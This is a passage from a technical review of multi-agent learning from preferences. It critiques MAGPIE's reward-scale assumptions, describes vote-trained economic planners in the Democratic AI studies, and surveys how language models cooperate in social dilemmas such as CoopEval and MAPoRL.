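On the production line, the sum was higher at the right speed because both teachers' values were in the same units. If stage one's reward model gave values twice as large, working fast would raise stage one's reward by 40 and lower stage two's by 30, so the sum would be higher when stage one worked fast. The same is true for any factor above 1.5. Assumption 7 would then hold, although the line would still waste 30 items. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on the units of the individual rewards, which are unrelated to how the line performs.

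The scale of a single reward function makes no difference to the best policy, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes. Scale matters when a program adds several reward functions together, but comparisons may not reveal it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of feedback can reveal about a reward, given unlimited data. Comparisons from a teacher who never makes a mistake reveal the order of the recordings but not the scale, since doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged. If the teacher's mistakes follow the pattern that the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the comparisons also reveal the size of the differences, because mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

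Mu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 2 passes over this distinction. It requires only that the reward models put recordings in the same order as the teachers, but then treats the models' totals as equal to the individual returns. Theorem 3 is more careful. It states that with enough comparisons, covering all the relevant situations, each agent's model approaches

αrᵢ(s, **a**) + β

for some positive α and some β. Nothing in this theorem makes α the same for every agent. Theorem 4, however, uses one α and one β for all of them. If the factors differ, the team maximises α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … instead, and on the production line α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 1 would be enough to make stage one work fast. (Differences in β matter less. In episodes of fixed length, they add the same amount to every policy's return.)

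A common factor would be justified if every teacher's mistakes exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the individual rewards. But the units of each reward model would then depend on how consistent its teacher is. Suppose two teachers care equally about a difference, but one notices it 95% of the time and the other 73%. The gaps in their reward models would be 3 and 1, so the more careful teacher would have three times as much influence on the team. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows a teacher's consistency to vary with the context, and describes estimating it together with the reward as an added challenge.

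The scale of the learned rewards is even less certain when the comparisons come from a program that never makes mistakes, such as the scoring rules in the MAGPIE experiments. If a reward model puts every pair in the right order, doubling its rewards brings its predicted probabilities for the right choices closer to 1 and improves the fit. The scale then depends on when training stops and on any limit to the network's output.

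### How errors in the reward models add up

Theorem 4 concerns reward models fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Suppose that each model is within εᵣ of αrᵢ + β for every state and joint action. A Nash equilibrium under the learned sum is then an ε-Nash equilibrium under the sum of the teachers' scaled rewards, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, where

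ε = 2nεᵣ / (1 − γ)

With n agents, the learned sum can be wrong by up to nεᵣ at each step, which adds up to at most nεᵣ/(1 − γ) over a discounted episode. ε is twice this bound because the models may overestimate the current policy and underestimate the alternative. With three agents and γ = 0.99, ε is 600 times εᵣ, so an error of 0.01 allows a gain of 6. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 100.

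Theorem 3 in Mu and colleagues' paper bounds the square of the error εᵣ, and this bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Halving εᵣ could therefore take 16 times as many comparisons. Mu and colleagues state that εᵣ itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which would require only four times as many, but the theorem does not support that rate. The bound also limits only the average error over the recorded situations, whereas Theorem 4 requires a limit that holds everywhere. A model could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about something rare in the recordings, such as a full buffer.

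Theorem 4 also measures success by what the teachers value. If the teacher for stage one overvalues speed, more comparisons only make the model reproduce that mistake more accurately.

### The penalty for disagreement

To encourage Assumption 7, Mu and colleagues add a penalty when they train the reward models. If agent i's teacher prefers recording B to recording A, the penalty is

0.02 × max(0, R̂(A) − R̂(B))

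where R̂ is the estimated team return, the total of all the reward models over a recording. The penalty applies when the teacher prefers one recording and the sum favours the other.

On the production line, the teacher for stage one prefers the fast recording, but the sum is higher for the slow one, at 60 to 50, so the penalty for stage one's model is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Training can reduce this penalty by further raising that model's estimate for the fast recording, which moves the sum towards the teacher's mistaken judgment. If the sum became higher for the fast recording, the penalty for stage two's model would push it back towards the slow one. Both penalties are zero only when the two recordings have the same estimated return, and the team would then have no reason to avoid wasting 30 items.

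This can happen because the system-wide goal does not appear in the formula. The penalty compares the teachers' judgments with estimates that come from those same judgments. It may help when a reward model has estimated its teacher's judgments incorrectly, but it provides no way to determine which teacher is right when two disagree.

Leaving out the penalty had little effect in the experiments, apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that their teachers already judged each agent's contribution to the team, so violations of Assumption 7 were rare. They recommend keeping the penalty as a safeguard for other tasks, but did not test it with teachers whose judgments conflict with the team's goal.

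### An equilibrium worth 7 instead of 11

Even if all seven assumptions hold, the agents can settle on a poor equilibrium. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a standard test called the Climbing game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
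| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start with C and have perfect teachers, who approve exactly the changes that raise the shared reward. Agent 1 cannot improve on 5 alone. Agent 2 can switch to B, which raises the reward to 6, and agent 1 can then switch to B as well, which raises it to 7. The procedure stops there because if either agent alone switched to A, the reward would fall to −30. If agent 1 always goes first, the agents reach 11 from only three of the nine starting points, those in which agent 2 already plays A.

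When agents share a reward, every best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán proves that a Nash equilibrium need not be a best joint policy and that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Choosing a good equilibrium is a separate problem, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls equilibrium selection. The abstract of the MAGPIE paper describes maximising the summed reward as "equivalent" to training a Nash equilibrium policy, but its Theorem 2 proves only that a maximum is an equilibrium.

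In MAGPIE's favour, the practical method tries to maximise the sum, while the idealised procedure can stop at any equilibrium. If the sum were correct, its maximum in the Climbing game would be 11, but a learner may not find it. While agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 2 also does best with C while agent 1 chooses at random. Both therefore tend to learn C first, and from there, improvements made by one agent at a time lead to 7.

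In an appendix, Mu and colleagues add a fifth theorem, that training converges to the best policy for the learned reward. They prove it for a simplified version of QMIX, assuming that the value of the best joint policy is a sum with one term for each agent. The Climbing game does not meet this condition, for the same reason that O-MAPL's weighted sum could not represent the value of lifting the crate.

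### Three particle worlds and a phone line

The experiments used a simulated phone production line and three small games from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which agents move around a two-dimensional plane. Each agent had its own scoring rule in place of a human teacher. The rule scored both recordings in a pair, and the one with the higher score counted as the preferred one.

| Task | What the agents do | What the scoring rules favoured |
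|---|---|---|
| Simple-Spread | Three agents cover three landmarks without colliding | Short distances to landmarks, no collisions |
| Simple-Speaker-Listener | One agent names a landmark and the other goes to it | For the speaker, naming the right landmark; for the listener, reaching the landmark named |
| Simple-Reference | Two agents with different partial information reach their target landmarks | Closeness to the targets, judged from what each agent can see |
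| Phone line | Three agents set the speed of circuit-board production, assembly and testing | Output, with deductions for full buffers and energy use |

Mu and colleagues ran MAGPIE and QMIX five times each. They trained QMIX on the true task reward and treated its performance as an upper limit. MAGPIE came close to QMIX in all four tasks, though in Simple-Spread it learned a little more slowly and ended slightly lower. It also came close to QMIX in versions of Simple-Spread with up to six agents. The length of the recordings made little difference to the final results, although longer recordings sped up learning slightly on the phone line.

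These results show that MAGPIE can turn suitable comparisons into a useful team reward, but not that it spares anyone the work of designing a reward, because Mu and colleagues had to design a scoring rule for every agent. In Simple-Speaker-Listener, the rules even determined the code that the agents would otherwise have had to work out together. Agents that learn to communicate can use any code, as long as both use the same one. Here, the speaker's rule favoured the landmark's own number, and the listener's rule favoured acting on that number.

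The phone line resembles the worked example. Items arrive at random at the first of three stages, and each agent chooses a low, medium or high speed for its stage. The shared reward at each step is

0.5 × (phones finished) − 1.0 × (overflow) − 0.02 × (energy used)

An episode lasts 250 steps. (As printed, the paper's formulas cap each buffer at its capacity before calculating how far it exceeds capacity, which would make the overflow zero every time. The simulation presumably calculates the overflow before applying the cap.)

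The scoring rule for the first stage counted the output of the whole line as well as the stage's own, and deducted points if the buffer at assembly overflowed. The assembly rule did the same for the buffer at testing. Mu and colleagues had thus written the main dependencies between the stages into the teachers' rules. Testing a rule that counted only the first stage's own output would have shown how well the summed reward works when a teacher sees too little.

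The reward models also assume that human teachers judge recordings by their total reward, which might not be true. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this assumption on 1,812 human preferences. A model based on total reward predicted them with an average error of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A model based on regret, or how far the behaviour fell short of the best available choices, reduced the error to 0.57.

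Mu and colleagues also tried multiplying the reward models instead of adding them, and found that adding was essential for successful learning. Multiplying can make two bad results look good. For example, if two agents have rewards of −2 and −3, the product is 6.

### When the teachers disagree

Mu and colleagues also compared MAGPIE with two methods that learn from team-level comparisons, including MAPT. MAGPIE did better than both on Simple-Spread and the phone line, but the test gave it a large advantage because the team-level methods received a random label whenever the agents' scoring rules disagreed about a pair of recordings. Mu and colleagues meant the random labels to represent an evaluator overwhelmed by watching the whole team.

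The rules could disagree often. If three teachers' judgments were unrelated, they would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs, so the rest would get random labels. Rules that all consider the team's output would agree more often. A human judge might well be unsure about the pairs the rules disagree on, but would hardly have to guess every time. Labels based on the true team reward, with a realistic share of errors, would have made a fairer comparison.

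One way to avoid the problem of scale is to keep the agents' rewards separate. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and Nika and colleagues estimate a reward for each agent and look for an equilibrium in which each agent pursues its own. Doubling one agent's reward does not change which policy is best for that agent, so the equilibria stay the same. But on the production line, stage one would work fast, because its own return rises by 20 and the loss falls on stage two. Adding the rewards can prevent this if the scales are right.

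A few judgments of the whole team could help set the scales. Suppose the team trains on w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. If a judge prefers the slow recording to the fast one, then 20w₁ must be less than 30w₂, so w₁ must be less than 1.5 times w₂.

Mu and colleagues left out team verdicts because people find it hard to evaluate many agents at once. A judge would need to give them only for pairs where the separate teachers disagree, which would limit the workload. But these are the hardest pairs to judge, because the judge has to decide how many finished phones make up for one that is wasted.

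## Letting people vote on the shared goal

Two managers of a production line may disagree about how much waste is acceptable, even if both understand the line perfectly. Adding up their judgments, as MAGPIE does with its teachers, gives more weight to the manager who scores on a larger scale. A vote avoids this by counting each person once, but it ignores how much each person cares.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes. The learning agent was the planner, which divided money among the players. In the final experiments, the players were people.

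### The investment game

In every round, four players each receive an endowment of coins. Each privately decides how many to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player, the "head", always receives an endowment of 10 coins per round. The other three, the "tail" players, all receive the same endowment of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group.

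Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three fixed rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the head player contributes 5 of their 10. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

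| Rule | Head's payout | Each tail player's payout |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The tail players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, but only while the head player keeps contributing. The head player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 it kept, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. The fund would then shrink to 19.2 coins and each tail player would get 6.4, the same as under the libertarian rule.

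A first experiment with 756 people showed a similar pattern. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer tail players learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, where players could benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and rose under the libertarian rule.

### Training the planner on simulated votes

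Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long. Koster and colleagues instead used roughly 4,000 records of people playing earlier versions of the game to train neural networks that imitated them. These simulated players also voted. A player's probability of preferring rule A to rule B was

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−1.4 (S_A − S_B))]

where S is the player's payout from the fund divided by their endowment, added up over ten rounds. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but the scores come from a fixed formula instead of a learned reward model. The researchers chose the formula because relative payouts had best predicted people's votes in pilot games.

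The planner was a neural network without memory that calculated each player's share of the fund from the current round's endowments and contributions. In each of 10,000 updates, the program simulated 512 games under the planner and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, then adjusted the planner to win more votes. The liberal egalitarian rule was the opponent because it had won a tournament of fixed rules among the simulated players. Koster and colleagues also tested planners on people, added the new games to the training data and trained again.

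The final planner roughly followed the liberal egalitarian rule, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

### How people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a fixed rule, in balanced order. The players knew them only as referees A and B and had to learn from experience how each one paid. They then voted and played four more rounds for money. Each referee's chance of running those rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

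The table shows the planner's share of the vote, calculated from the counts in the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022).

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
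| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| All groups | 66.1% | 60.8% | 53.8% |

(The published article gives 54.5% for the last figure, because it divides the same 951 votes by a smaller total.)

The planner won overall against every fixed rule, but only narrowly against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, most people preferred the liberal egalitarian rule. The article combines these groups with the next most unequal ones and reports no reliable difference.

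Koster and colleagues also tested the planner against human referees. They trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players gave the planner 62.4% of their votes. The human referees gave tail players too little credit for contributing generously from a small endowment. The referees had practised on only a few games, while the planner had trained on about 10 million simulated ones, although Koster and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of experience with fairness.

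### What the votes measured

People mostly voted for the referee that had paid them more. Relative payout was the only measure that predicted votes no matter which rival the referee faced. In a questionnaire, the strongest predictor was which referee people thought would be better for them individually. Their views on fairness and on what was good for the majority also predicted their votes, so self-interest was not the only motive. Nobody voted directly on how much equality or total gain the group should aim for.

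A planner that counts such votes has an incentive to take from the minority. Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and two referees start out equally popular. One referee then moves one coin per round from the head to the tail players. Over ten rounds, S falls by 1 for the head and rises by 1.67 for each tail player. The voting formula now gives that referee an expected 2.9 of the 4 votes, up from 2.

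The head can stop contributing, which limits how much the tail players can gain by outvoting it. Koster and colleagues trained another planner with simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mainly the tail players. With real people, the head soon stopped contributing and the tail players lost out too. Of 736 people, 57.2% preferred the original planner. Even a selfish majority had a reason to keep the head contributing. If the tail players produced all the wealth themselves, they could outvote the head without reducing their own earnings.

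Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" but say it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. This makes redistribution easier to defend, but it does not protect the head, and in another setting the disadvantaged could be the minority. Koster and colleagues also suggest adding protections to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities. The preprint mentions constraints that promote fairness or protect particular groups, but does not endorse them. Someone would still have to choose these constraints, and people may disagree about them as much as about the goal.

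Their other reply is that people should have the final say on whether to adopt a rule. The preprint adds that people keep some control by choosing the rival rules. But *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method in which people don't choose the rivals. The method starts with a random rule and repeatedly trains a new one to win votes against its predecessor. After about seven rounds, the result was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues also recommend choosing voters carefully and using more sophisticated voting rules, and they concede that votes alone leave out deliberation.

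A majority vote may also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three managers rank total gain, equality and sustainability as follows.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total gain | Equality | Sustainability |
| 2 | Equality | Sustainability | Total gain |
| 3 | Sustainability | Total gain | Equality |

Two of the three prefer total gain to equality, two prefer equality to sustainability, and two prefer sustainability to total gain. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever goal the planner pursues, a majority would prefer a different one. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle in their tournament of fixed rules.

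### A shared pool that can run out

In the investment game, players received new coins every round whatever they had done before. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, instead studied a shared pool that players could exhaust. Their planner maximised the group's total gain, as Baumann and colleagues' did, and was not trained on votes. They used a questionnaire afterwards to ask people what they thought of it.

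The pool starts full, with 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner offers units to four players, who each keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% before going back into the pool. If the planner offers each player 50 units, the pool just refills if each returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3. A player who keeps all 50 gets 35.7 more that round, but the pool drops to 150.

Under an equal rule, a player who returned nothing gets the same offer as everyone else in the next round. Under a proportional rule, each player's offer is proportional to what they last returned, so a player who returned nothing gets nothing. That player is then permanently excluded, because they have no units to return.

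The other three now share 150 units, so each still receives 50 and can keep 14.3 per round without shrinking the pool further. The group's total gain is a quarter lower, and the excluded player bears the whole loss. If the three readmitted that player on equal terms immediately, everyone would receive 37.5 and could keep only 10.7. To refill the pool first, the three would each have to return 47.6 and keep just 2.4 for one round. Three players who voted only to maximize their own income would therefore leave the fourth out, although readmission would raise both total gain and equality in the long run.

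### Total gain, equality and sustainability

Koster and colleagues first trained the planner on simulated players that imitated people, then tested it on 640 new participants. Forty groups of four played under each of four rules, including a mixed rule that averaged the equal and proportional offers. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in what the players kept. It is 0 if all four players keep the same amount and 0.75 if one keeps everything.

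| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The article's wording could mean that all four players were active in 55% of the lasting games, but that would not be a whole number of games.)

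Each of these measures can mislead on its own. The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients because the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little. The proportional rule preserved the pool almost as often as the planner did, but always by losing at least one player. The planner's total gain was about 150% greater than that of the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules.

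The relationship between total gain and equality also depended on the rule. Among games that lasted 40 rounds, those with a higher total gain tended to be more unequal under the proportional rule (a correlation of 0.69 between total gain and the Gini coefficient) but more equal under the planner (−0.5). But adding a penalty for inequality to a retrained planner's objective lowered the total gain in simulations, according to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024).

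A pool that lasts 40 rounds may still run out later. In much longer games with simulated players, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule.

### A simpler rule drawn from the planner

The planner typically withheld offers from players who had returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues turned the second pattern into a formula. If R is the number of units in the pool, player i is offered

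w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of the last returns), where w = (R/200)²²

The weight w on equal division is 1 when the pool is full, but only 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180 and 0.002 at 150. The rule is therefore almost purely proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. Simulations suggested that readmitting players earlier would give them too little to take part properly.

In tests with people, this rule produced about the same total gain as the planner and distributed it more equally. A retrained planner later produced a higher total gain than the simpler rule, but again with more inequality. Even so, players rated the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

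These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes in the investment game. Each group rated only the rule it had played under. The instructions also explained how the simpler rule worked but said only that the planner aimed to make all the players as much money as possible, so part of the preference may have come from the explanation. Even so, a planner that maximises total gain does not necessarily give people the rule they like best.

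### Voting on what artificial learners should do

The links between the three goals come partly from the pool itself, so they can also arise when the players are programs. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied how exclusion, sustainability and inequality are related when independently learning agents share a pool.

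To steer such agents by vote, the people responsible for them would have to judge the group from outside. These people would receive no payouts, so the formula that predicted the players' votes would not work for them. The planner would need a model fitted to votes on recordings of the whole group, showing how much it produced, who received it and whether the supply lasted. Outsiders have already voted on what programs should do. Tacchetti and colleagues describe systems that combined people's preferences to match donations with charities and to prioritise kidney patients.

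The learners could replace the networks that imitated people, which would make it easy to simulate more games. But they would also adapt to each new rule, so voters should see how they behave after adapting. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a training method with two loops that could make this possible. In the inner loop, fresh learners adapt to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, the planner changes the rule more slowly, based on results from many groups of learners. This method steered simulated players toward stable outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. It was also used to train a rule for dividing a public fund, which worked with people too.

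Agents can adapt to a rule by exploiting it. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the AI Economist, a planner that set taxes for simulated workers. Some of the workers learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Its designers had set the planner to maximise total income multiplied by equality. Voters could choose a different balance between the two, but they would need to see the tax avoidance to know what their choice had led to.

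The simulations of self-interested players in the investment game come close to a test with artificial learners. Each player contributed e/(1 + exp(−g)) coins, where e was its endowment and g was a number it adjusted after every round in the direction that would have raised its own earnings. The preprint describes testing planners on learners with different learning speeds and starting points. However, these learners' votes were determined by the formula for human players. The experiment therefore examined how a planner trained on votes handles learners that adapt, but not how people would settle a disagreement about what the learners should achieve. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* extends the problem to networks where every participant has their own pool. There too, the researchers set the planner's aims, which were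 cooperation and sustainability.

A fuller test would record the same learners after they had adapted to each of two rules, ask people to vote between the recordings, and train a planner on the votes. New voters would then judge the planner's rule with newly trained learners. The researchers would also have to decide who can vote, since the pool's owners and the people who depend on it may want different things.

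## Language models trained singly and placed in groups

In the voting experiments, people judged how a rule had worked in a group of four. People who help to train a language model usually judge one model's answer to one request. They compare two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices, typically through the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then learns to give answers y to requests x that maximise

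E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A pair of answers is quick to compare, and everything in them came from the model in training. A group's result may appear only after many messages, and it depends on other models that the developer may not know about.

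*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that initial training gives language models no experience of real interaction among several parties. According to Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, later training of agents usually treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. They give the example of web crawlers that gathered training data from small code-hosting sites and together accidentally took some of the sites down. A judge who compared two recordings of one crawler would probably have preferred the recording in which it downloaded more. Neither recording might have shown any harm, because one crawler alone might not have overloaded the site.

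### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how already trained language models behave together. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. Every combination of models played each of four games three times. The prompts left out the games' names and told each model to maximise its own points.

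| Game | Rules | All defect | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2 | 1 each | 2 each |
| Public goods | Three players each keep a point or put it in a fund, which grows by half and is shared equally | 1 each | 1.5 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, but whoever named it gains 2 and the other loses 2 | 2 each | 5 each |
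| Trust | One player decides whether to invest more, the other whether to share the returns | 4 each | 10 each |

The newer models nearly always defected, except for GPT-4o (released in 2024), which cooperated about half of the time. In the public goods game, GPT-4o contributed only about 20% of the time.

Defection is the correct response to the prompt's selfish instruction in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result therefore shows that training did not make the models cooperate against that instruction, but not how they would act if told to serve the group. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, which is usually only one part of such a model's training. That would require testing the same model before and after training on human feedback.

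### Changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues next changed the rules of the games and left the models as they were. They tried four kinds of change.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see each other's last three moves. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see how the new partner has played. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had played.
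- **Mediator.** Players can hand their move to a program whose plan everyone knows.
- **Contract.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on the proposals and played under the winner.

A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and staying out earns at most 1. If the other player stays out, the mediator defects, which is the best reply. A good contract could make a lone defector transfer 1.5 of its reward to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 for defecting. The players agree on this transfer in advance, whereas Baumann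 and colleagues' planner had to learn one when it could only move reward between agents.

The table shows how well each change worked. Average payoffs show how often the models cooperated in two of the games, because each cooperative move adds 1 point to the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma and half a point in the public goods game. The last two columns combine all four games on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

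| Rules | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Payoff, all games | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 17% | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 10% | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of change, so the differences in results come from how the models handled the changes. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium. Under the reputation rules, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which gave them little reason to build a good reputation. Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps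 because a player who punishes one free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player.

The ranking also depended on the game. Tewolde and colleagues included a Stag Hunt as a check. The models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5 in this game under the unchanged rules. The simple reputation rule raised the average to 4.96, while contracts raised it only to 4.33. Contracts may have been too complicated for GPT-4o and Qwen, which did worst with them.

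The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. This changes the mix of models but not how any of them behaves. Such competition can favour cooperation or work against it, depending on the rules. Under the unchanged rules, GPT-4o lost points because it was willing to cooperate, so it disappeared and payoffs fell further. Under the other rules in that column, the models that remained cooperated almost all the time.

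Rule changes work only where someone can apply them. A contract needs a party that can enforce the payments, and a mediator needs the players' trust. No people helped design or choose the rules, although they could have voted on the proposals in the models' place.

### Why a fixed partner is a poor teacher

A model takes what it has learned into new settings, whatever the rules there. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, argue that models learn to collaborate only if they train together. Their reasoning resembles the threshold in the Stag Hunt. Suppose that two agents work on a problem for two turns. Working independently earns R_ind per turn. Collaborating earns a smaller amount, R_col, in the first turn, but if both collaborate, each earns R_syn in the second turn instead of R_ind. If the partner collaborates with probability p, collaborating is worthwhile when

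p (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

With rewards of 0.6 for working independently, 0.3 for collaborating and 1 for success together, the probability p that the partner collaborates has to be at least 0.75 for collaborating to be the better choice. A model that trains with a fixed partner who collaborates 70% of the time will therefore learn to work alone, even though the pair would do better together.

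Park and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 10 and 20 turns. A learner with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50–70% of the time, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. They calculated the second result as an equilibrium, without training the pair. In practice, two learners that both start below the threshold can still discourage each other from collaborating, as in the Stag Hunt.

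### Training models to discuss a problem

Park and colleagues then trained language models together. Two agents based on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own. Another model, the verifier, had been trained on questions with known answers to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct. The reward came from the verifier, and no person judged the discussions.

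An agent's reward for an answer depends on the verifier's scores for that answer and for all the agents' later answers. With one turn left and no discounting, the reward is the average of the agent's current score and the group's average score on the next turn. A poor first answer that scores 0.2 earns 0.55 if both agents then score 0.9. A safer answer that scores 0.5 earns only 0.5 if both agents then score 0.5. The reward can therefore encourage an agent to offer an unfinished idea that helps its partner.

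The agent receives the same reward even if its partner would have reached 0.9 without the idea, so the reward doesn't establish whether the idea helped. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that credit assignment becomes harder when rewards depend on long exchanges between several models. Park and colleagues also tried bonuses for agents that corrected themselves or led the majority to the right answer, but these brought only a modest further gain.

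The researchers trained the agents on one task and tested them on another to check that they had learned to discuss and not just to answer one type of question. The tasks were school mathematics and natural language inference, which asks whether one statement follows from another. In the tests, three agents each gave an initial answer and revised it twice, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

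| Agents | Mathematics, first answer | Mathematics, final answer | Inference, first answer | Inference, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7% | 64.0% | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Trained together on the other task | 67.7% | 72.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% |

Discussion made the original model slightly worse but improved the trained agents. The agents' first answers were the same as the original model's because the researchers trained the agents only to revise their answers. Even on a task used in training, the agents were no more accurate than the original model when they answered alone, so the gain came from the discussion.

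Park and colleagues selected the best tenth of 12,800 discussions between untrained models and trained a model to copy them. Its final accuracy in mathematics was 11 percentage points lower than the original model's. Copying a successful discussion may not teach a model how to respond when its partner makes a different mistake.

*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) trains two models in turn, one that plans a task and one that carries out the steps. The planner learns to prefer plans with lower perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the text better. This reward also comes from a model, not from people. The paper argues that no round of training lowers the pair's expected reward. The pair may still miss the best result, as agents that improve one at a time can in the Climbing game.

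### Each model rewarded for its own payoff

Park and colleagues' agents all did well if the group found the right answer. Piche and colleagues instead trained language models in games where the players' interests conflict, and the rules supplied the reward automatically. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then each say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

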